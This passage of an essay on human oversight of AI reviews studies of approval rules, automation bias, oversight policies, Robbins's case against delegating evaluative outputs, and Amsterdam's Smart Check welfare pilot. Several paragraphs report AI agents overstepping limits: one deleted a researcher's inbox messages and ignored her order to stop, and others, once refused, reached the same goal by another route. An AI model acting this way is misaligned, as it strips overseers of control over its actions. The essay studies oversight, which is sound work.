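| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to participants | 53.9% | 10 |
| Participants set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The participants who wrote rules did worst because they rarely decided in advance whether to permit an action. For each kind of action they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, so their confidence is not evidence that they were in control.

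Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant who agreed to $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. A full agenda would contain purposes and considerations as well as rules. Still, most of these users put off the difficult questions, which is a reason to doubt that users will settle such questions in advance.

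People who were asked to approve each action did much better in this experiment than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that more than a third of the agent's actions were out of bounds and the requests described them in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long run of harmless ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure, but if the rarity of bad actions explains the difference, people will supervise worst when a machine is almost always right.

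### Knowledge to judge the output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice despite evidence against it. The obvious remedy is to tell people that the machine may be wrong and let them overrule it.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI with recruiters and bankers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train software that graded these people as applicants for jobs and loans. Then 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany picked one applicant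 from each of twelve pairs, and earned more if the person they picked had performed well.

About a third of the professionals chose without software. Another third saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

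Professionals who used the discriminatory program followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals without software tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair program and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one, which also shifted choices against Italians. Participants who used the fair program still tended to prefer their compatriots.

Yet these professionals often overruled the software. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this "algorithm aversion", the opposite of automation bias. But even a small influence is enough to discriminate if it always favours the same group. If recruiters made 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and the software's influence led them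 to pick the man 55 per cent of the time, they would hire 550 men and 450 women, even if each recruiter often overruled the software.

The hard part of overseeing a machine is knowing when to overrule it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

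Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same kind of interface for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

If people's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, both would be wrong about a review in 0.45 × 0.27, or about 12 per cent, of cases. An overseer who always chose the right answer when the two disagreed would get the other 88 per cent right, but the participants reached 69. For birds, the same calculation gives 95 per cent, and the participants came close with 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

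The experiments predate today's AI models. As the models improve, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews, where the person with the final say makes the results worse. But the analysis compares average performance, so it does not show whether a person who slightly lowers the average might still prevent a rare catastrophe, which is what Amoroso and Tamburrini want from a fail-safe.

Explanations are often proposed as a way to give overseers the knowledge they lack. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, neither explanations nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In some cases, the person in charge has no explanation to use.

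In February 2020, US authorities revoked Eyal Weizman's permission to travel under the visa waiver programme two days before his trip. Weizman directs Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London. The Intercept's *Homeland Security Algorithm Revokes U.S. Visa of War Crimes Investigator Eyal Weizman* (2020) reports that an officer at the American embassy told him an algorithm had identified a security threat associated with him. The officer did not know what had triggered the algorithm. In a statement quoted in The Times of Israel's *Expat Israeli rights activist says algorithm led him to be barred*, Weizman said the officer suggested it might be his activities, his contacts, places or hotels he had visited, or some pattern among these. The embassy asked him for fifteen years of travel history, including who had paid for the trips.

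On this account, the officer could not have learned from the flag whether it was a mistake, however long he studied it. He could only investigate Weizman afresh, with information Weizman had to supply. The account comes from Weizman, and the officer may have known more than he was allowed to say. The Intercept also notes that the Department of Homeland Security had paid a firm called DataRobot to test software for identifying high-risk passengers, but this does not show that DataRobot's software flagged Weizman.

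### The power to change it

Weizman's officer belonged to an institution that could reverse the decision. Other overseers have formal authority that they hesitate to use. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thirteen of their recruiters and bankers, the participants described themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the software. An employer who wants discrimination corrected would have to tell employees so and make it safe for them to act on it.

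Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem in aviation and medicine, which they call the "authority gradient", a term from aviation. When one person far outranks another or has much more experience, the junior one may not speak up about a mistake. Something like this could easily happen to a clerk whose managers have told her that the new software outperforms the staff.

The power to intervene can also fail technically with AI agents. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Refusing a request may not stop an agent either, because agents commonly look for another way to reach the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, reports that one practitioner refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another route, and could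 no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. A refusal counts as control only if it covers the result the user wants to prevent as well as the particular command.

### Green's two objections to oversight policies

Governments often accept an algorithm on the condition that a human oversees it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

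Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having somebody approve everything the software decides. But giving people discretion to overrule the software does not guarantee that they will correct its errors either. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. When American judges depart from software's recommendations about releasing defendants before trial, they often do so to keep people in jail. They also tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can make matters worse, since in some experiments they increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations.

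Whether a judge's departure from a score is an error depends on what the decision is supposed to achieve. If the score predicts only whether a defendant will be arrested again, a judge may depart from it for good reasons that the software doesn't account for. Green accepts that such software leaves out things judges must weigh. Treating Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score is much harder to defend in this way.

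Green also argues that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because if the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about its errors and fairness remain.

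The overseer can then become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If a detective caught nine out of ten wrong matches and accepted every correct one, she would still accept about ten wrong matches and four correct ones out of every 100, so most of the people she investigated would be the wrong people. Even excellent oversight cannot make such a system reliable, and the people who bought it bear more responsibility than the detective does.

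### When oversight improves results

Some evidence is more encouraging. Green cites a study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that scores reports of child neglect. The people identifying birds did better with software than they or the software did alone. In both cases the overseers were good at the task or may have had information the software lacked.

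Green reports that people make better use of an algorithm if they have to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A recruiter who has already written down why she prefers April can compare her reasons with the software's recommendation of Abigail. This process takes about as long as deciding without the software, and many employers will not want to pay for that time.

Feedback is another promising measure. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the software's, had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For AI agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that approval requests should preview an action's effects. The hope is that users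 would then review the requests more closely, but researchers still have to test this.

It may work better still to give people and machines separate parts of the task. In over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer to the whole problem. Only three experiments assigned separate parts in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but could easily be due to chance.

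Much of the failure therefore comes from poor design, which companies can change. A company that interrupts its users hundreds of times, shows them commands without explaining the consequences and never tells them whether their decisions were right should expect them to approve nearly everything. Even with good design, overseers would still have a difficult task. As Green explains, drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than people do, and then ask the same people to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. This is less of a problem when the overseer has her own evidence, as a doctor examining a patient does, than when she sees only the machine's output.

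### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Green wants agencies to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before they adopt it, and to let the public or an elected body approve or reject the justification. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval in this way before they use surveillance technology. Green does not conclude that algorithms should run without people, or that governments should never use them.

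The agency must first ask whether some principle rules out using the algorithm. If none does, the algorithm's proper role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if open and rigorous tests have shown it to be accurate and fair enough for what is at stake. A decision requires discretion if somebody must weigh conflicting goals in a particular case.

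| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on members of the public, then testing the officials who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep recording when officials override the algorithm and whom this affects. If the generic program in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had been a real proposal, it would have failed in testing, before any employer used it to reject a woman.

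Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the algorithm and leaves people in charge by default. This default isn't neutral, because officials also make mistakes and discriminate. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and fairly than public servants do, but replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. Measuring existing practice by the same tests would be fairer and would let the public compare the two.

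The tests cannot settle every case, even when officials perform well in them. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance it makes possible, and more accurate software or a more attentive detective would only make that surveillance more effective. Green therefore wants governments to ban some uses before anyone discusses how to supervise them. The philosopher Scott Robbins would also decide what machines may produce before asking how people should control them, but he looks for a general rule, while Green mostly relies on bans that scholars and campaigners have already proposed.

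## The argument that the choice of outputs comes first

Most work on meaningful human control is about how to supervise, explain or correct a machine that somebody has already decided to use. Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, compares this to putting security cameras in children's bedrooms and then writing rules to protect the children's privacy. People don't do that, because they have already decided that cameras don't belong there. Robbins wants governments to make the same kind of decision about machines that label people as terrorists or choose whom to shoot.

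The argument he has developed over several works comes down to four premises:

1. People have meaningful control over an output only if someone can answer for it.
2. To answer for some outputs, a person has to give the considerations that justify them.
3. Opaque machine-learning systems do not supply those considerations.
4. No safeguard that people add makes up for this.

If all four are true, people cannot have meaningful control over such outputs when an opaque machine produces them. Robbins concludes that people should choose a machine's outputs before they work on controlling it. *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) is his bluntest statement of this view, arguing that all current attempts at meaningful human control have fallen short because nobody took this first step.

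Robbins (2020) demands someone who can answer because he believes people cannot delegate moral accountability to machines. *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* describes a white neighbourhood whose residents keep calling the police about a "suspicious" person. The police will probably question him, and he will learn that the residents don't want him there. If they called only because he is black, others can hold them to account for calling him suspicious, but nobody can hold a camera to account.

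### Which outputs somebody must justify

Robbins argues that whether an output needs a justification depends on the output itself, not on who or what produces it. He asks his daughter why when she hits her brother, but if she suddenly starts to dance, he accepts "I don't know" as an answer. Calling someone a terrorist needs a justification, whether an analyst or a program does it. He told Delta, the newspaper of Delft University of Technology, that intelligence analysts should have to state a reasonable suspicion before their agency starts collecting all of a person's information, with or without AI.

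A good record does not justify a particular output. If a sniper who had never killed a civilian shot a child, her superior would not accept her record as a justification. Even a correct output can be unjustified, as it would be if a program flagged a dangerous criminal because of his race.

Robbins thinks many opaque programs need no explanation. A bank's software blocks a suspicious card payment, and the customer says whether she made it. Another program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and is about 30 seconds faster. He argues that software that examines photographs of moles can also be opaque, because a biopsy will show whether a flagged mole is cancerous.

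The medical examples are less safe than they look. Doctors biopsy only the moles that the program flags, so a cancer it classifies as harmless may go unnoticed. Robbins argues that the emergency-call program cannot cause harm, because an operator without it would have missed the same cases. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. So whether the program is harmless depends on how its users behave, which is a question about control.

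### Why explanations may not help

Robbins calls his objection to explanations a Catch-22. Suppose a program puts a man on a terrorism watch list and explains that he is Muslim, lives in a poor neighbourhood and likes *The Godfather*. An analyst can reject this only if she knows that these are bad grounds. If the program instead reports that he often writes about jihad in online forums, has downloaded a terrorist magazine and frequently uses an encrypted messaging service, she can accept it only if she knows that these are good grounds. But Robbins argues that if she already knows the good grounds, engineers can write them into an ordinary program as explicit rules, and machine learning is unnecessary.

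He accepts that explanations can point to considerations nobody had thought of. If the program responds to searches for a particular material, analysts might investigate and find that people can make bombs with it. He thinks the analysts should then add the material to the rules, but still not let the program decide.

The dilemma is weaker than it seems, because it is easier to recognise a good reason than to list all good reasons in advance. Robbins's own discussion of the tracking condition includes an example. Someone who downloads the magazine and looks up how terrorists evade surveillance appears dangerous, until an analyst learns that the person is writing a doctoral thesis on counter-terrorism. The analyst sees at once that this changes the case, whereas engineers relying on explicit rules would have had to foresee that students, journalists and novelists could have innocent reasons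 for doing the same. An analyst may also know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should have, and machine learning can help estimate those weights.

However, an explanation lists only the information the program used. If the program had no data about the thesis, the analyst has to discover it herself. Explanations are therefore of little use to someone who sees only the screen and can't investigate the case independently.

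### Ethical machines and human supervisors

Some engineers hope to build ethical reasoning into machines so that people would never need to stop them. Robbins and the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe examine seven reasons for doing this, including that such machines are inevitable, that the public would trust them and that they would reason better than people. They reject all seven and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Robbins adds that building such machines means delegating the most meaningful decisions to them, which gives up on human control instead of securing it.

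Formosa and Ryan reply that robots will probably need moral skills as they enter richer social settings, and that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly. Even if they are right about the benefits, that doesn't settle the dispute over control. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a machine's response to human moral reasons is part of human control. Robbins thinks that even a machine that judged well would take the judgement away from people.

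Robbins sees difficulties besides automation bias in using a human supervisor as a safeguard. People fit what they see into the story they expect, which he calls assimilation bias. In an example from Noel Sharkey, a drone operator looking for terrorists gets an instruction from a program to strike. She sees people loading bales of hay onto a truck and mistakes the bales for rifles. Confirmation bias makes this worse, because she looks for evidence that the program is right and misses evidence that it is wrong. Someone who only monitors a machine also loses practice in judging it. If a car has driven itself perfectly for six months, its owner may be unable to tell whether a sudden swerve will prevent a crash or cause one.

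Supervising an AI agent may itself require AI. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), a paper on military agents, argues that people could follow what such agents were doing only through another agent or AI tool, which would also have to interpret what was happening.

### What else people can control

A supervisor usually steps in at the end, when the machine has already produced its output. In 2023, Robbins examined each word of the phrase "meaningful human control" to show how much else there is to control. "Meaningful" can describe the person, who has to be competent: a child cannot supervise a self-driving car, and a layperson cannot check software that reads X-rays. "Human" can refer to designers, operators or governments, or to the people whom a machine affects. For example, a cyclist has some control when she catches a driver's eye and knows that the driver has seen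 her, but she loses it when the car drives itself.

He also separates the things that people might control:

| What people can control | One of Robbins's examples |
|---|---|
| Training data | Of 2,436 skin images with a recorded skin colour, only 10 showed darker skin, so a doctor should give less weight to the software's results for dark-skinned patients |
| Inputs | Hiring software that reads applicants' social media could respond to signs that a woman plans to have children |
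| Outputs | Software that labels people "high-risk" can cost them a visa, unlike software that finds objects in pictures |
| Contexts | Factories keep people away from industrial robots |

After people have chosen an output, they still have to decide which mistakes matter most. In an example from his dissertation, 20 of 1,000 air travellers are terrorists. A program that flags nobody classifies 98 per cent of the travellers correctly but is useless, because it finds no terrorists. Another program flags ten people, nine of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 90 per cent. Its recall, the share of terrorists it finds, is 9/20, or 45 per cent. If engineers make it flag more people, it will usually find more terrorists but also accuse more innocent travellers.

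For opaque machines, Robbins recommends "envelopment", an idea he takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A dishwasher works well because its makers enclosed a simple machine in a box instead of building a robot that stands at the sink. Similarly, people can accept an opaque machine if they know its training data, function, possible inputs and outputs, and the limits within which it operates. For instance, they might use an opaque robot to detonate terrorists' bombs as long as nobody is nearby.

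Robbins points out that an envelope doesn't show that the machine's function is acceptable. His dissertation therefore ends with four necessary conditions for meaningful human control in counter-terrorism. Agencies must collect the training data in line with liberal democratic values. The people the system is meant to protect must help legitimise its task. Engineers must create an envelope. Finally, nobody may delegate outputs that require explanations to the machine. Robbins suspects that the outputs requiring explanations are evaluative ones with serious moral consequences, such as the label "suspicious".

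### Weizenbaum and Moor

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers should not do certain things even if they can. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and he was alarmed that some psychiatrists expected such programs to treat patients. He opposed using computers to replace people in work that involves respect, understanding and love, or to do work that demands wisdom, such as a judge's. He also warned that many large programs had grown beyond anyone's understanding, which made it easier for people to disclaim responsibility for the results.

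The philosopher James Moor was more permissive in his 1979 article *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* He thought that whether a computer should make a decision usually depends on evidence about how competent it is and what would happen if it decided. If a computer diagnosed diseases better than doctors, it could be wrong not to use it. But he thought computers should never decide people's basic goals and values.

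Robbins excludes more than Moor does. Moor could accept software that labels people "suspicious" if it had a good record and served goals that the police had chosen. Robbins could not, because someone would still have to justify each label. Weizenbaum's objection is more fundamental than the argument from missing considerations, because he would reject a computer therapist even if it could give a good reason for everything it told a patient.

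### Does the choice really come first?

Robbins shows that each safeguard can fail, and in his dissertation he calls explanations and ethical reasoning insufficient. But an insufficient safeguard may still be useful, and several may be sufficient together. If three independent checks each caught half of a program's wrong labels, one in eight would get past all three. Real checks often miss the same errors, so the benefit may be much smaller. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, human review caught almost nothing that the automatic screening had missed.

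The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) agrees with Robbins that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. But it often blames poor implementation, and calls for carefully structured oversight.

Robbins could answer that he is concerned with justification, not with the number of mistakes. Even if the checks caught 99 of every 100 wrong labels, a traveller who wrongly missed her flight would deserve a reason. Sometimes a person can give one without knowing how the machine works. If a detective treats a flag as a tip and makes an arrest only on evidence she gathered herself, she can justify the arrest. But she can't explain why she investigated this man, which matters a great deal if the investigation is itself a burden.

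Defenders of the tracking condition can also reply that it already covers the choice of outputs. Tracking covers distal reasons, which include people's reasons for using a machine or keeping it away from a task. If the public has good reason not to let software decide who is a terrorist, software that does so fails to track that reason, however closely somebody supervises it. Wood similarly argues that people can establish control by limiting where and how they deploy a system and by tying each deployment to a particular human decision. On this view, choosing a machine's outputs is already a way of controlling it. Robbins seems to partly agree, since in 2023 he treated government bans on certain uses as a form of human control.

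The dispute is therefore partly about words, but a decision to deploy a machine does not justify each of its results. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* makes this point about weapons, arguing that if the intentions of developers and commanders cannot explain a particular outcome, their judgement is not serving the purpose people wanted it to serve. Similarly, an airport director may have excellent reasons for installing a program and still be unable to tell a traveller why it picked her. Robbins is also largely right about what researchers do in practice, since the design methods of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues and of Calvert mostly assume delegation.

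The most serious difficulty is that whether a task is fit to delegate often depends on how much control people would have. A clinic that can do biopsies has better reason to use the mole software than one that cannot. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a system for allocating humanitarian aid, settles both what to delegate and what people control with one rule: the system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. People set the weight of each consideration and can read those weights when they ask why the system ranked someone low. The paper recommends automating quickly where a mistake would cause a wasted trip, and slowly where it would deprive someone of aid. It would make little sense to approve the ranking before finding out whether anyone has time to review it.

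Robbins's own argument supports this objection. He excludes some outputs because opaque machines cannot supply the considerations behind them and no safeguard helps, so he must examine the available control before he can say which outputs to exclude. A necessary condition also doesn't have to come first, just as a car needs both brakes and steering but engineers can design them together.

The choice of outputs strictly comes first only if some outputs are wrong no matter how good the control is. Cameras in children's bedrooms are one example, because close supervision would not make them acceptable. To show that the output "suspicious" is another, Robbins needs reasons that would still hold if the machine could explain itself.

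### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on the model and test results obtained by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Caseworkers had been referring irregular-looking applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people and find more errors, saving €2.4 million a year and sparing up to 125 people from debt collection.

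Smart Check was not a black box. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which in its simplest form adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic:

*risk score* = *c* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅).

Here *c* is a constant and the *x*s are fifteen facts about the applicant, such as her assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The program learns each function *f* from 3,400 past investigations, and people can plot the function to see how a fact such as assets affects the score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity.

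Even so, the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team changed how much different cases counted in the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public register of algorithms, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff would receive training and written instructions to counter automation bias.

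In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. It was biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals. The official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot that November.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of fifteen benefit recipients, advocates and others, had told the city to stop the experiment. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent, though the model also looked for honest mistakes. The city had followed some of the council's advice, such as dropping age from the model. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme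 Check* (2024) credited the council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm, but the council's main advice had been not to use the algorithm at all. In January 2024 the Amsterdam City Council (2024) abolished the Participation Council, citing an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly.

Robbins's premise about opaque machines hardly applies to this model, because officials could see what affected the score, but his distinction between causes and justifications still applies. If a woman's score rose because she had several addresses, an investigator could see that in the model without knowing whether it justified asking for her bank records. Even if the investigator later cleared her on the evidence, she would already have gone through the investigation.

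The pilot also shows that an incomplete safeguard can work. Tests showed that the model was unfair and ineffective, and the city stopped before using it on every applicant. But the tests covered only fairness and effectiveness. If the model had passed, the city would probably have continued, and the Participation Council's objection would have been just as strong. More oversight might not have satisfied the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

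Smart Check largely met Robbins's demand for an envelope, since the city knew and published the system's data, inputs, outputs and purpose. It did much worse on his demand that the people concerned help legitimise the task. Welfare clients' representatives had rejected it, and city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

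Stopping the model did not remove the discrimination. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, and it had found in its own analysis that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates also objected to the city's distrust of welfare recipients, which does not depend on whether a person or a program does the flagging.

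Robbins's rule might not even have excluded Smart Check. Engineers had trained the model to predict whether an investigator would find an error, which is a checkable fact, although the city's label, "worth investigating", sounds like a judgement about what officials ought to do.

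## Telling descriptive outputs from evaluative ones

Keeping machines from producing evaluative outputs requires a way to classify labels such as Amsterdam's "worth investigating". Robbins proposed one in 2020, using the example of a photograph of a man. An image-recognition program might output "man", "black bag" and "inside", which are descriptive. It might also output "suspicious" or "dangerous", which Robbins calls thick evaluative outputs because they both describe the man and express a judgment of him. "Bad" would be a thin evaluative output, since it expresses a judgment but describes almost nothing.

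Robbins would restrict machines, especially opaque ones, to descriptive outputs. The station's software would report that somebody is "loitering" and "solitary", and the guard would decide whether that makes him suspicious. She can check on the screen whether he is alone. People also keep control over which facts justify a judgement. In his dissertation, Robbins suggests a similar division for armed forces. Software could search images for groups of people carrying weapons, and analysts could check in the same images that the people are armed.

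He does not think a machine with evaluative outputs really evaluates anything. He compares it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. The toy has no opinions, but a person who follows its advice has still let it supply an evaluation.

### Thick and thin terms

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" for such concepts in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the idea with the word "selfish". People who call an act selfish normally mean to criticise it, but an act is selfish only if the person put herself ahead of others to some degree. A listener who hears only that the act was "bad" learns hardly anything about what she did.

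Williams described thick concepts as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether they apply depends on the facts, and when they do, they often give somebody a reason to act. "Suspicious" fits this description, since whether it applies depends on how the man behaves, and if it does, the guard has a reason to walk over to him.

"Descriptive" is harder to define. Väyrynen's examples include "square", "gold", "wombat" and "unequal in income", but he doubts that a neutral definition can do much better than a long list of words that people generally regard as describing what is rather than what ought to be. The boundary may also be vague for words such as "honest".

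Engineers can roughly test whether an output is descriptive by asking whether two people who disagree about what is good, or what anyone should do, could still agree on whether the output is correct, given the same evidence. A strict guard and a lenient one watching the same recording can agree that a man has a black bag but disagree about whether he is suspicious, without either having missed anything.

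### Sorting harder cases

When a program reports a tumour in a scan, its output is descriptive. A biopsy can show whether it is right, and doctors who would treat the patient differently can agree on the result. The word "tumour" is frightening and nearly always gives people a reason to act, but an output does not become evaluative just because people care about it. "Needs surgery" is evaluative because it depends on how the patient weighs the dangers of an operation against the time she might gain.

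A predicted credit default is also descriptive, although it concerns the future. If a bank defines default as three missed payments within two years, "12 per cent chance of default" estimates how likely that is without judging the borrower. The bank cannot check the figure against one person's outcome, but it can check whether about 12 of every 100 borrowers with that score default. The output becomes evaluative when the software converts the 12 per cent into "poor credit" or "decline".

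The label "high risk" mixes description with evaluation. PHIL-RISK, a European research project on the philosophy of risk, concluded that "risk" and "safety" are thick concepts that can't be reduced to description alone, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. They are still partly factual, since people can be wrong about whether a bridge will hold, whatever they think about how safe bridges should be. But the word "high" adds a judgement about how much risk is too much, and the label often leaves out what the risk is of. A judge should react differently to a 20 per cent chance that a defendant will miss a court date and a 20 per cent chance that he will kill someone. Software that states the event and its probability leaves the judge to decide how much risk is too much.

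Ranking job applicants by years of experience is descriptive, while ranking them from best to worst is evaluative, even if the ranking consists entirely of numbers. "Best candidate for the sales job" evaluates somebody in one particular respect, as does Väyrynen's example "good with children". If an employer instead ranked applicants by predicted sales in their first year, the ranking would be a prediction, and the employer would have made the evaluation by deciding that sales are what matters. But if two applicants are as hard to compare as Kozlovski's Abigail and April, software that ranks one as better has supplied an evaluation that nobody at the company made.

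Suppose a bank's managers write a rule to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of their income. A program applies the rule and prints "refused". Judged by its wording, this output is evaluative because it tells the clerk what to do, but the managers had already made the evaluation and the program only did arithmetic. Robbins does not object in principle to such a program, which might apply the rule more consistently than a tired clerk would. He objects to one that derives its own rule from past loans in a form nobody can read. Both programs may print the same word, so wording alone cannot determine whether an output is evaluative. It also matters who decided what the output depends on.

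A summary written by a language model can contain every kind of output at once. Suppose a caseworker asks for a paragraph on a welfare applicant's file. "She reported her new address two weeks after the deadline" is descriptive, while "she failed to disclose her address" also suggests blame. Telling the model to avoid such phrases would help, but would not make the whole summary neutral. If the model mentions the late report and omits the hospital stay that explains it, every sentence is true and the applicant still looks dishonest. The caseworker can apply the rough test to each sentence but not to the choice of facts, which depends on what matters to the decision. She could reduce the problem by listing beforehand the facts every summary must include.

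Actions fit the classification worst, because an action is neither true nor false. When the research head's AI agent declines a meeting with a student, it may not use any evaluative words, but the refusal implies that the meeting was not worth her time. Yet if every action counted as evaluative, a thermostat that turned on the heating would break Robbins's rule. Based on the two loan programs, we could instead ask whether a person had already decided what should happen in such a case. If the research head told the agent to decline all meetings on Fridays, it carries out her decision, but if she told it to keep her time free for important people, the agent's software determines who is important.

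*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes software that uses confidence thresholds to decide whether to act, get another evaluation or refer the case to a person. Somebody has to choose those thresholds. If the research head thinks one wrong refusal is as bad as twenty interruptions, the agent should refuse without asking her only when the chance that it is right exceeds 95 per cent. At exactly 95 per cent, the expected harm of refusing is 0.05 × 20, or one interruption, the same as the harm of asking her.

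### Whether description and evaluation come apart

Robbins treats "suspicious" as a description with the element "bad" added to it. Philosophers disagree about whether thick terms divide up in this way. Väyrynen reconstructs an argument against it by the philosopher John McDowell, and illustrates it with the word "lewd":

1. If "lewd" consisted of a neutral description and a separate disapproval, an outsider could learn the description without understanding the disapproval. She could then predict which new things people would call lewd.
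2. Somebody who cannot even imagine her way into the sexual morality behind the word could not make these predictions.
3. So "lewd" does not consist of those two separable parts.

This affects anyone who wants to program a machine to use such words. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that spelling out a thick concept naturally involves assuming that its descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated.

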